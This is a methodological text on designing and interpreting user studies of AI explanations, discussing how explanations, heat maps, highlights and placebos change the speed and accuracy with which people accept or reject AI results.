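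The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants may still have mistaken a one-sided argument for an independent check.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model-written explanation |
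|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted, H (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted, F (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
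| Trust in the checking material (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The two derived rows follow from accuracy A, the acceptance rate P and the error share e = 0.3:

$$H = \frac{P + A - e}{2(1-e)}, \qquad F = \frac{P - A + e}{2e}$$

Compared with the whole article, the passages cut the time by 28% and the explanation by 45%, and both aids reduced workload. Neither overall accuracy (p = .08) nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. The explanation looks like the best aid when judged on time, overall accuracy and workload.

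But people who saw the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for those who saw the passages and 26% for those who saw the whole article. Irons and colleagues also compared accuracy on wrong answers and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. Overall accuracy obscured this because the explanation group accepted nearly every right answer, and 70% of the answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been about 69% with the explanation and 82% with either the passages or the whole article.

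Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation, while bias (c) is −0.35, −0.07 and −1.15. So the explanation mainly made people much more willing to accept answers. It is unclear whether it also made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because H is so close to 100% that a change of one percentage point moves d′ by 0.2 or more.

The passages had a smaller drawback. People who used them rejected about 16% of the right answers, against 9% with the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough information to judge it. This fits their finding that the differences between groups depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For answers that combined several pieces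 of information, such as the main finding, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation (p = .02). They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

The groups trusted their checking material about equally, but people who saw the explanation had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = .57). This correlation can't establish whether trust or acceptance came first, because someone who has accepted nearly everything may well conclude that the AI is usually right.

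The times cover only correct judgments. Correct rejections made up about 29% of these with the passages but 15% with the explanation, because the explanation group caught fewer errors. If rejecting an answer took 15 seconds longer than accepting one, this difference alone would make the explanation group look about 2 seconds faster on average. The actual gap was 7.6 seconds, so the difference in rejections is unlikely to explain all of it.

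### Combining speed and accuracy in one number

Some researchers combine the two measures. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, describes several such scores, including the rate of correct responses, which is accuracy divided by mean time. For people whose job is to catch errors, a more relevant rate is the number of wrong results they reject per hour. With T as the mean time in seconds, these are

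$$\text{correct judgments per minute} = \frac{60\,A}{T}, \qquad \text{errors caught per hour} = \frac{3600\,e\,(1-F)}{T}$$

Irons and colleagues' averages give 1.1 correct judgments per minute with the whole article, 1.5 with the passages and 1.9 with the explanation. The number of errors caught per hour works out to 17, 26 and 17, respectively. These calculations use the times for correct judgments as an estimate for all judgments. The explanation gives the highest rate of correct judgments but is no better than the whole article for catching errors. Neither rate includes the errors that people let through, which come to about 6 an hour with the article, 6 with the passages and 25 with the explanation.

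A person can score high on either rate by answering quickly without reading anything. When 70% of the answers are right, accepting every answer after two seconds produces 21 correct judgments per minute, and rejecting every answer after two seconds catches 540 errors per hour. Vandierendonck tested five combined scores in four sets of simulations. In three of the sets, every score changed when the simulated people merely became more or less cautious. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* had preregistered the rate of correct responses as a measure but replaced it because of such limitations. A combined score is a convenient summary, but it can't replace separate figures for time, H and F.

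### When the explanation is extra reading

In Irons and colleagues' study, the passages and the explanation replaced a whole article, so the time they saved is hardly surprising. A heat map, by contrast, gives the searcher something to look at in addition to the photograph.

In 2021, Vasu and colleagues tested heat maps in a search task with 476 crowd workers. Each worker received a photograph of an object and had to find at least 12 more images of the same kind of object in an archive of about 123,000. There were 24 kinds of object, from spoons to dining tables. The workers marked results as relevant or not, and the system used their marks to re-rank the rest. Each worker did the task twice, once with heat maps on the results and once without, in random order and with a different object each time. The main measure was how many images of the target the search had found by the end.

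The maps made little difference for objects that usually appear in simple scenes. For the 12 classes that appear in the most cluttered scenes, such as forks, books and sinks, users found an average of 18.9 images per search with maps and 17.7 without. The researchers reported this as a gain of 6.5% (p = .09, with a significance threshold of 0.1). For the 12 classes of smaller objects, the averages were 18.6 with maps and 17.9 without (p = .18).

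Even the result for clutter is weak evidence. The researchers defined the cluttered group after plotting the results for each class and seeing that the classes with gains tended to appear in busier images. A pilot had already suggested a link with clutter, so the idea did not come entirely from these results, but the researchers had also used the pilot to choose the classes. The p-value does not account for choosing the grouping afterwards, and a threshold of 0.1 is lenient. Two independent comparisons at that threshold would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time.

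The maps also slowed people down considerably:

| | Images found, with / without maps | Time, with / without maps | Images per minute, with / without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cluttered scenes** | 18.9 / 17.7 | 589 s / 441 s | 1.9 / 2.4 |
| **Small objects** | 18.6 / 17.9 | 626 s / 491 s | 1.8 / 2.2 |

In cluttered scenes, people with maps found more images but took a third longer, so they found about 20% fewer per minute. They spent most of the extra time on individual judgments. They marked 39.6 results with maps and 37.9 without, but the time per marked result rose from 11.6 to 14.9 seconds. In uncluttered scenes, people with maps took about 30% longer and found no more images.

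The extra time could account for the gain. Without maps, people found an image every 25 seconds, so another 148 seconds at that pace would have given them about six more. Even at a fifth of that pace, they would have matched the 1.2 extra images found with maps. This comparison is rough because searches slow down as the easy images run out. Stopping both searches after the same number of minutes would have shown whether the maps or the extra time produced the gain. Still, 62% of the workers agreed at least slightly that the maps made the system easier to use.

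An explanation can save time even when it adds something to read, if it spares people a harder task. Rahimi and colleagues (2021) studied document search by asking 51 crowd workers to choose the one document out of five that matched a described need. The workers saw either the usual short extracts or the extracts plus a phrase stating which aspect of the topic each document covered. With the phrase added, correct choices rose from 66% to 91%, and the average time for a correct choice fell 22%, from 32.4 to 25.4 seconds.

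These are large gains in speed and accuracy, but the test favoured the explanations. The study tested the idea behind GenEx, a system that generates such phrases, before testing any phrases GenEx produced. The researchers simulated the search results and explanations by hand, treating the sections of a Wikipedia article as separate documents. Each described need matched one section, so an accurate phrase about each section's content nearly gave away the answer. A model's phrases would sometimes be vague or wrong, and the study couldn't measure how people would respond to those.

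The timing raises smaller doubts. The times come only from correct choices in the 167 searches, out of 240, where most workers chose correctly both with and without the phrase. This leaves out many of the searches in which the phrase made the difference between a wrong choice and a right one. The timer also restarted whenever the mouse had been idle for two minutes. Finally, the paper reports a second pair of averages that weights each search equally. These also show that the phrase saved time, but the reduction is 35%, from 35.7 to 23.1 seconds, rather than 22%.

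*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations on a simulated smartwatch, whose very small screen makes extra reading especially inconvenient. The 44 participants watched 30-second videos of everyday activities, imagining that they were the person wearing the camera. The watch then recommended an action, such as opening a playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it. Each participant did ten trials in each of four conditions, and the study timed each decision from the end of the video.

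Every kind of explanation slowed people down. Explanations written as an ordinary sentence or two added 4.6 seconds compared with no explanation. A structured version, which showed only the inferred goal, activity, object and location, added 1.9 seconds. A version that showed this structure automatically when the system had low confidence, and showed it only on request otherwise, added 2.7 seconds.

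The structured version that was always visible also raised acceptance by about 7 percentage points compared with no explanation. Wang and colleagues did not score the accepted recommendations as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the increase was an improvement. The structured format was 2.7 seconds quicker than ordinary sentences, but that shows only that it was easier to read.

### When saved time is a benefit

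Saving time is clearly a benefit when people accept no more wrong results than before and reject no more right ones. A few explanations seem to meet that standard. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a language model's step-by-step reasoning for mistakes. They located the faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the steps, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. The interactive formats also shortened the task.

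When people decide faster but accept more incorrect results, it suggests that they are skipping checks. In Zheng and colleagues' study of clarifying questions, for example, people who had answered the questions read faster, but they accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% compared with 61%. Their reading time was about the same whether or not the recommendation contained an error.

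Recording whether people open the evidence is a more direct measure. Zheng and colleagues' participants opened at least one source for 37% of recommendations after clarifying questions and 46% without them, but the difference was not significant. Irons and colleagues also logged openings, but used them to exclude articles for which participants had hardly opened the checking material. They also excluded any article that someone finished in under 30 seconds. These exclusions make the comparison of the materials cleaner, but they remove people who would skip checking in practice.

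Often an explanation saves time and changes both kinds of error, and then its value depends on what the errors cost. Take 1,000 extracted answers, 300 of them wrong, and suppose that people check them at the rates Irons and colleagues found. Suppose also that someone then looks up every rejected answer in the full article, at 45.8 seconds each:

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model-written explanation |
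|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 12.7 h | 9.2 h | 7.1 h |
| Looking up rejected answers | 3.6 h | 4.5 h | 1.7 h |
| Total | 16.3 h | 13.7 h | 8.8 h |
| Wrong answers left in the dataset | 79 | 58 | 178 |

On these figures, the passages are better than the whole article because they take less time and leave fewer errors, though that may not hold for answers that draw on many parts of an article. The explanation saves another 4.9 hours compared with the passages but leaves 120 more wrong answers in the dataset, which is about 2.4 minutes saved for each additional error. That might be acceptable for a rough list of articles to read later, but almost certainly not for a dataset used in a medical review.

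## What the explanation is compared with

How much an explanation seems to help depends on the comparison condition, meaning what participants see if they don't get the explanation being tested. In Irons and colleagues' study of extracted facts, the model-written explanation cut the time per correct judgment by 45% compared with showing the whole article, but by only 23% compared with showing three passages. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so the choice of comparison condition determines which question an experiment can answer.

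An explanation changes several things at once. People have more to read or look at, so they may spend longer on the item. They may learn facts that the bare result lacks. They may also take the explanation as a sign that the system is confident, or assume that a system able to explain itself must be competent. Any of these could change people's judgments even if the reasoning in the explanation were worthless. Researchers can rule some of them out by giving them to both groups:

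| What the comparison group sees | What both groups then share | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No result (the person alone) | Only the task | The result and its explanation together change judgments |
| The result only | The result | Adding the explanation changes judgments, for whatever reason |
| The result and a confidence score | The result and a sign of the system's confidence | The explanation does something that the score doesn't |
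| The result and an empty or mismatched explanation of equal length | The result, the amount of text, roughly the reading time, and the impression of a system that explains itself | The content of the explanation matters |
| The result and the raw evidence | The result and the facts behind it | Selecting or interpreting the facts for people changes their judgments |

### The person alone, or the result alone

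Comparing an explained result with no result at all tests whether the whole system is useful, but provides little evidence about the explanation itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true, with 16 people in each of five conditions. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, and people who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT were right 74% of the time. But the explanation included a verdict that was right for 78% of the claims, so someone who copied it and ignored the reasoning would have scored about 78%. Because no group saw the verdict alone, we can't tell whether the reasoning contributed to the 15-point gain. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) has the same gap, since its control group saw neither a prediction nor an explanation.

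Showing the comparison group the result alone removes this problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the resulting difference in average accuracy the behavioural value of the explanation. This is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to add explanations to an existing search engine, because users will get the explanations and everything that comes with them. The developer can't learn from it why the explanations help or which part of them to keep.

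In the study of persuasive explanations by Marusich and colleagues, three groups saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The texts were similar in length and reading difficulty. People followed the prediction more often with the neutral explanation than with none (p = .03), and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. More persuasive wording did not raise reliance further. This suggests that having an explanation mattered more than how persuasive it was. But no group saw a text without explanatory content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of the content that all three styles shared.

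### Confidence scores and highlighted sentences

If an explanation works mainly by showing how sure the system is, a confidence score could do the same job with less reading. Researchers can test this by giving the comparison group a score, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) did in a fact-checking study. They learn more from a factorial design, which tests every combination of the components, so that the explanation appears both with and without the score.

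Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) used a two-by-two design in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. Faceted filtering means narrowing search results by category. Their system had assigned genres to films based on plot summaries, so that someone could ask for films that are both comedies and romances, for example. The system made mistakes, and participants had to catch them.

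Each of 200 crowd workers read 40 plot summaries and decided whether each film belonged to all two or three genres shown. For half the films, at least one genre was wrong. The workers judged ten films with each of four interfaces, in an order that the researchers varied with a Latin square. The basic interface showed the summary and the genres. Another added a coloured bar for each genre showing the system's confidence, from 0% to 100%. A third let people click on a genre to highlight the sentences that counted towards it, with the more influential ones in brighter colours. The last had both features.

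| | Neither | Confidence scores | Highlighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Results accepted, P | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Right results accepted, H | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Wrong results accepted, F (derived) | 66% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Time per film | 43.4 s | 45.5 s | 45.2 s | 45.0 s |
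| How understandable people found the system (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The paper reports the acceptance rate and recall, which is H, but not the false acceptance rate. Because half of the results were wrong, the acceptance rate is the average of H and F, so

$$F = 2P - H$$

For the basic interface, this gives 2 × 73.3 − 81.0 = 65.6%.

Confidence scores alone left accuracy unchanged at 57.7%, although people found that interface easier to use and understand, and less work. Highlighting lowered false acceptance by 6 to 8 points but barely changed the share of correct results people accepted, so it did not simply make people more suspicious of every result.

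The factorial design gives two estimates of how much highlighting adds to accuracy: 2.7 points without scores and 4.5 points with them. Their average, 3.6 points, is the main effect of highlighting. Scores add an estimated 0 points without highlighting and 1.8 points with it, so their main effect is 0.9 points. The difference between the two estimates is the interaction, which is 1.8 points for either feature. Each main effect uses data from all four interfaces, so a factorial experiment can study two features with about as many people as it would need to study one.

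Qu and colleagues did not use this advantage. They compared the four interfaces in pairs. Compared with the basic interface, accuracy was significantly higher with both features together, but not with highlighting alone. They suggest that the scores help people interpret the highlights, which would be an interaction between the two features, but they did not test for it directly. A second accuracy measure, which allows for the difficulty of each set of films, gives this suggestion some support. On that measure, both features together were significantly better than highlighting alone.

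The design rules out several explanations for the benefit of highlighting. Everyone could read the whole summary, so the highlights added no facts or text. They also did more than signal confidence, because they reduced false acceptance from 67% to 59% when the scores were already on the screen. People spent about 45 seconds per film in every condition, so the benefit did not come from studying the films for longer.

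The highlights may have directed people to useful evidence. For example, the system labelled one film as Crime. The most influential sentence described an insurance agent, and the word "agent" presumably gave it that influence. A reader who sees this has a good reason to reject the label. But clicking through the genres may also have made people consider each one more carefully, whatever the highlights showed. A comparison with an interface that highlighted sentences at random could have separated these two effects.

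Even with both features, people accepted 59% of the wrong results. Qu and colleagues give this rate as about 40%, but their number is the share of accepted results that were wrong.

### Placebo explanations

Random highlighting would be a placebo explanation, with no usable information. The idea goes back to an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. An empty reason was less effective when the favour was larger.

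In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up diet app. Three groups of ten people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as a note that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations of how the app calculated calories and nutrients and how certain it was.

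Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a difference of four to none could be due to chance (p is about .09 by Fisher's exact test). The placebo also had some content. It told people that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The study measured trust and compliance but not accuracy, since the salad was neither a right nor a wrong choice.

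Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers use placebos as a baseline, but few have done so. *Beyond Satisfaction* is a recent exception. Its 189 participants worked out the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw an explanation they could learn from, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group saw a placebo, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The third saw the correct answer with no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help.

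The average error on the test was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with none. Real explanations led to significantly lower error than placebos (p = .003), but not than no explanation (p = .07). People did earn significantly larger bonuses with real explanations than with none (p = .04). An equivalence test indicated that the average errors with placebos and with no explanation were within half a year of each other. Length is unlikely to account for the benefit of real explanations, because at least some placebos were longer. In one example, the placebo had 33 words and the real explanation had 19.

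A placebo can also do harm, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found in an image classification experiment that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. It therefore seems best to include both a placebo group and a group with no explanation. If the real explanation beats only the placebo, the reason may be that the placebo made people trust the AI less.

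Writing a convincing placebo is difficult, so some researchers use an explanation from a different case, which already has the right style and about the right length. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this with explanations of electricity forecasts in *Quality Without Usefulness*. The explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, and the comparison with mismatched texts showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. Language models stood in for human judges, so the finding may not hold for people, but the method would work just as well with them. However, a mismatched explanation may mention facts that plainly don't fit the case, which could make people suspicious.

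*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an image experiment whose placebo was a map of whatever stands out in the picture, regardless of what the model used. The researchers included it because any map might make people more engaged with the task. In a hotel search, such a map might highlight a bright lamp or a patterned carpet. If analysts judged matches equally well with this map and with the system's own, any benefit would not come from knowing what drove the similarity score.

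Participants' expectations matter too. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a report from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes research in which people performed better merely because they believed an AI was helping them. Researchers should therefore describe the system the same way to every group. If they tell only one group that it is testing a new explainable AI, the description could affect performance as much as the explanation does.

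### Raw evidence

A placebo explanation controls for the amount of text but not for new facts. If an explanation states that a hotel was renovated in 2019, people may judge a photograph more accurately because they now know about the renovation. To find out whether the explanation itself adds anything, researchers have to give the comparison group the same facts in another form.

In one task in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of comparison reverses the apparent effect of an explanation. The language models had to judge how large the error in a forecast was. They were right 35.8% of the time with the forecast and its input data, and 41.7% when they also had statistics on the forecasting model's errors and on how much each input had contributed. When an explanation that put these statistics into words was added, they were right 39.2% of the time. The explanation seems to help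 by 3.4 percentage points compared with the forecast and input data alone, but to hurt by 2.5 points compared with the same facts without the explanation. Neither difference was significant.

Si and colleagues made a similar comparison with people. One group received ten Wikipedia paragraphs in place of ChatGPT's explanation and was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the explanation. So the explanation had almost no advantage in accuracy over the raw evidence, but it was much faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53. This comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the group with the paragraphs saw no verdict and had about 1,900 words to read. The paragraphs also contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. (Citations that don't support the answer would weaken this kind of comparison in the same way.)

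Adding the explanation to the paragraphs, rather than replacing them, makes a cleaner comparison. Doing so raised people's accuracy from 79% to 87% when ChatGPT's verdict was right, but lowered it from 54% to 43% when the verdict was wrong. Neither change was significant with 16 people per group. The pattern suggests people followed the verdict more often, not that they understood the evidence better.

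### An ideal explanation

Researchers can also replace the system's explanation with the best one they can devise. If people do no better with that explanation, a better algorithm for generating explanations probably won't help, and the problem lies in the format, the instructions or the task. If it helps and the system's own explanation doesn't, the algorithm is the part to improve.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested saliency maps. They assigned 43 people with some experience of machine learning to seven groups. One group saw no maps. The other six each saw one type of map, either from one of two standard methods or an ideal map, and saw it either only while learning about the models or during the test as well.

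In the first task, people chose which of two neural networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one on images of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains or buses. The ideal map highlighted a vehicle if the network detected a train or bus, and some other object if it did not. If both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter highlight. Anyone who understood these rules could read the correct choice from the maps. In the second task, people predicted whether a network would change its answer after part of the image was blurred. The ideal map for this task gave useful hints but did not always reveal the answer.

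| | No map | Ideal map during learning only | Ideal map during learning and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better network | 67.8% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Predicting the effect of blurring | 56.9% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

None of the improvements was significant. People saw the maps but not the rules behind them, and they interpreted the maps in very different ways. In the first task, 41.7% of those with ideal maps noticed that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps, but this did not clearly improve their choices.

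The study is too small to show that ideal maps don't help. With about six people per group, the 95% interval for the gain from having the ideal map throughout is roughly −5 to 21 points in the first task and −5 to 27 in the second. Im and colleagues warn that they could have missed very small improvements, but the intervals are wide enough to include large ones too. A stronger test would use more people and include a group that learns the rules. If that group did well, clearer instructions might be enough to make the maps useful.

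A calculation can serve a similar purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts were positive or negative. It estimated that explanations that helped people make full use of the information in the texts could raise accuracy by about 10% and 15%, respectively, over the prediction alone. Researchers can make this kind of estimate before recruiting participants. If the estimated gain is close to zero, they will learn little about the explanation from a failed experiment.

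### Optional, edited and simulated explanations

Even with a good comparison condition, a study's results depend on whether people look at the explanation. Participants in Qu and colleagues' study had to click to see the highlights, and kept them on about 61% of the time. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering highlights, which may differ from the effect of reading them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the difference between what was offered and what people read was larger. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with the help of a language model, whose answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Four of the eight answers had links, but 189 people never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had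 links but didn't click. This 12.8-point gap can't be treated as the effect of reading the sources, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* raises the related possibility that people notice a source without considering what it contains. Showing the evidence automatically to a random half of participants would give a fairer estimate of the effect of seeing it. An optional explanation is still the right thing to test if the finished product will have one.

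Where an explanation comes from limits what a study can establish about a real system. Qu and colleagues made their highlights by having the same classifiers that had assigned the genres score each sentence separately. The highlights were therefore reasonably faithful to the system, although, like Dong and colleagues' heat maps, they showed only supporting evidence. Eiband and colleagues' app had no working algorithm.

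Editing can also remove clues that people would have in practice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had ChatGPT explain why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and made only minor edits for readability and structure. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Correcting the contradictions would have removed this warning sign and made the explanations look more misleading than they were.

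Simulated explanations can instead overstate the benefit. Rahimi and colleagues wrote the phrases for their document search by hand, and these were close to ideal explanations, so the study's large gains show what such phrases could achieve at their best.

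## Keeping people, results and order from distorting the comparison

A confound is anything besides the explanation that differs between the conditions and affects people's judgments. If the group with heat maps is more observant or judges easier photographs, it will do better even if the maps are useless. A good comparison condition controls what people see alongside each result. Researchers control the other differences by deciding who gets which condition, in what order, and with which results.

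Confounds are easy to introduce by accident. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 people compare a photograph of a robber with three faces that a program had supposedly returned. None of the faces was the robber's. In one task each face came with a random confidence score, and in the other with a random note about the person's past. The notes influenced whom people picked, but the scores did not. Of those who picked someone in the task with notes, 51.2% chose whichever man was described as having convictions for similar crimes, compared with the third expected by chance.

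Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that race, rather than the contrast between stories and numbers, may explain why the notes swayed participants more than the scores did. All the faces were White in the task with scores and Black in the task with notes, and 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to identify, and they are more easily swayed when a judgment is hard. Stewart and Kukucka could have avoided the confound by giving half of the participants the opposite pairing of faces and information.

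### Differences between people

The standard way to deal with differences between people is random assignment, in which a computer picks each person's condition by chance. Even unmeasured traits, such as eyesight or patience, then have no systematic connection with the condition. The groups can still differ by luck. If 40% of people are experts, two groups of 20 will often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points in their share of experts, and occasionally by 30. With 200 people in each group, a gap of more than 10 points is rare.

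Statistical tests allow for this kind of luck. But researchers who know in advance that expertise matters can do better by randomising experts and non-experts separately, so that each condition gets half the experts and half the non-experts.

A within-participants design removes stable differences between people from the comparison, because each person serves as their own control. Someone with poor eyesight, for example, has it in every condition. The drawback is that people learn the task, get tired, and carry habits from one condition into the next.

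### Practice, fatigue and carry-over

Suppose everyone judges hotel photographs first without heat maps and then with them. Any improvement might come from practice. Researchers can prevent this by counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that practice and fatigue affect all conditions equally. With two conditions, half of the participants start with each. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but a well-chosen set of four is enough. Here is one for the four interfaces that Qu and colleagues tested in their film study:

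| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Scores | Both | Highlighting |
| 2 | Scores | Highlighting | Basic | Both |
| 3 | Highlighting | Both | Scores | Basic |
| 4 | Both | Basic | Highlighting | Scores |

This is a balanced Latin square. Each interface appears once in every position and directly follows every other interface once. If people gain two points of accuracy with each block, practice adds 0, 2, 4 and 6 points in the four positions, which averages 3 points for every interface. A simpler Latin square, which shifts the order along by one place for each group, also balances the positions, but it puts the scores interface straight after the basic interface in three of the four groups.

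Counterbalancing doesn't work if one condition changes people more than another. Highlighting may teach people to look for the sentence behind each genre, and they may keep doing so once the highlights are gone. Suppose an explanation in a two-condition study adds 6 points of accuracy while it is shown, and half the gain persists afterwards. People who get the plain condition second will then score 3 points higher on it than they otherwise would. That raises the plain condition's average by 1.5 points, so the measured benefit falls from 6 points to 4.5.

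Researchers can check for this by comparing only each participant's first block, completed before they have seen another condition. This discards half of the data and lets differences between people affect the comparison again. If an explanation is likely to teach people something lasting, a between-participants design is safer.

### The difficulty of the results

A within-participants study needs a different set of results for each condition, because nobody can judge the same pair of hotel rooms afresh a second time. Some sets will be harder than others, so researchers need to rotate the sets as well. One participant judges the first set with the basic interface, another judges it with highlighting, and so on until every set has appeared equally often with every interface. In a between-participants study, researchers can give everyone the same results.

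Which results are wrong also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate when it made mistakes on easy items than when it made them on hard ones. Two sets with three errors each could therefore leave different impressions of the system if the errors are obvious in one set and subtle in the other.

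Results can also be too easy or too hard to show whether an explanation helps. If everyone judges them correctly without help, an explanation can't raise accuracy (a ceiling effect). A floor effect occurs when the results are so hard that people guess in every condition. Researchers can find such results in a pilot study and drop them. The pilot should show people the comparison condition, because picking results on which the explanation happened to help would bias the main study in the explanation's favour.

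Stewart and Kukucka had 91 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of faces, then kept the three candidates rated most similar to each of two photographs. Even these candidates had average ratings of only 2.7 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Real facial recognition systems search far larger databases and return closer lookalikes, so the researchers think their study probably underestimates how easily people can be misled.

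### Rank as a cue

The top result in a list is usually more likely to be right than the twentieth, so people can judge by rank without looking closely at the images. Fingerprint examiners work with ranked lists from an automated identification system, which compares a crime scene print with a database and returns the most similar prints. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011; journal version with two colleagues, 2012) tested how the order affects examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidates as part of their normal casework. In some lists, they put the matching print in one of four positions, from first to last.

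Examiners were more likely to miss the match when it was low on the list, either ruling it out or calling the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong print, it tended to be near the top, even if the right one was further down. The matching print's similarity score made no detectable difference.

The wrong identifications are strong evidence about the effect of rank only if the researchers also shuffled the non-matching prints, as Stewart and Kukucka say the researchers did. If they had moved only the matching print, the others would have stayed in order of similarity, and examiners might have chosen the top ones because they looked most like the crime-scene print.

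Stewart and Kukucka's own task has a similar problem. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. People rated the three faces 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 for similarity to the robber on a seven-point scale. The score, the position or both could have caused the differences in ratings. Assigning the scores to positions at random would have separated the two effects.

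In a study of explanations, rank distorts the comparison if it differs between the conditions, and it can hide an effect even if it is the same. If the right results are always at the top, people can accept the first few and reject the rest, and they will look accurate with or without heat maps. Researchers can avoid this by putting the results in a random order for each participant, or by showing them one at a time.

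However, shuffling removes the order, which is useful information in real use. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, point out that if 95% of matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. They report that the Dutch police are considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. A study meant to predict how people will use an existing ranked list should keep its order, with every result in the same place in all conditions, and report accuracy separately for high and low ranks.

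### How many results are wrong

Researchers often make 30% to 50% of the results wrong, as Irons et al., Palod et al. and Qu et al. did. Real systems may err far less often. Overall accuracy depends on the share of wrong results, which is one reason to report H and F separately. But people may also behave differently when errors are rare, which would change H and F too.

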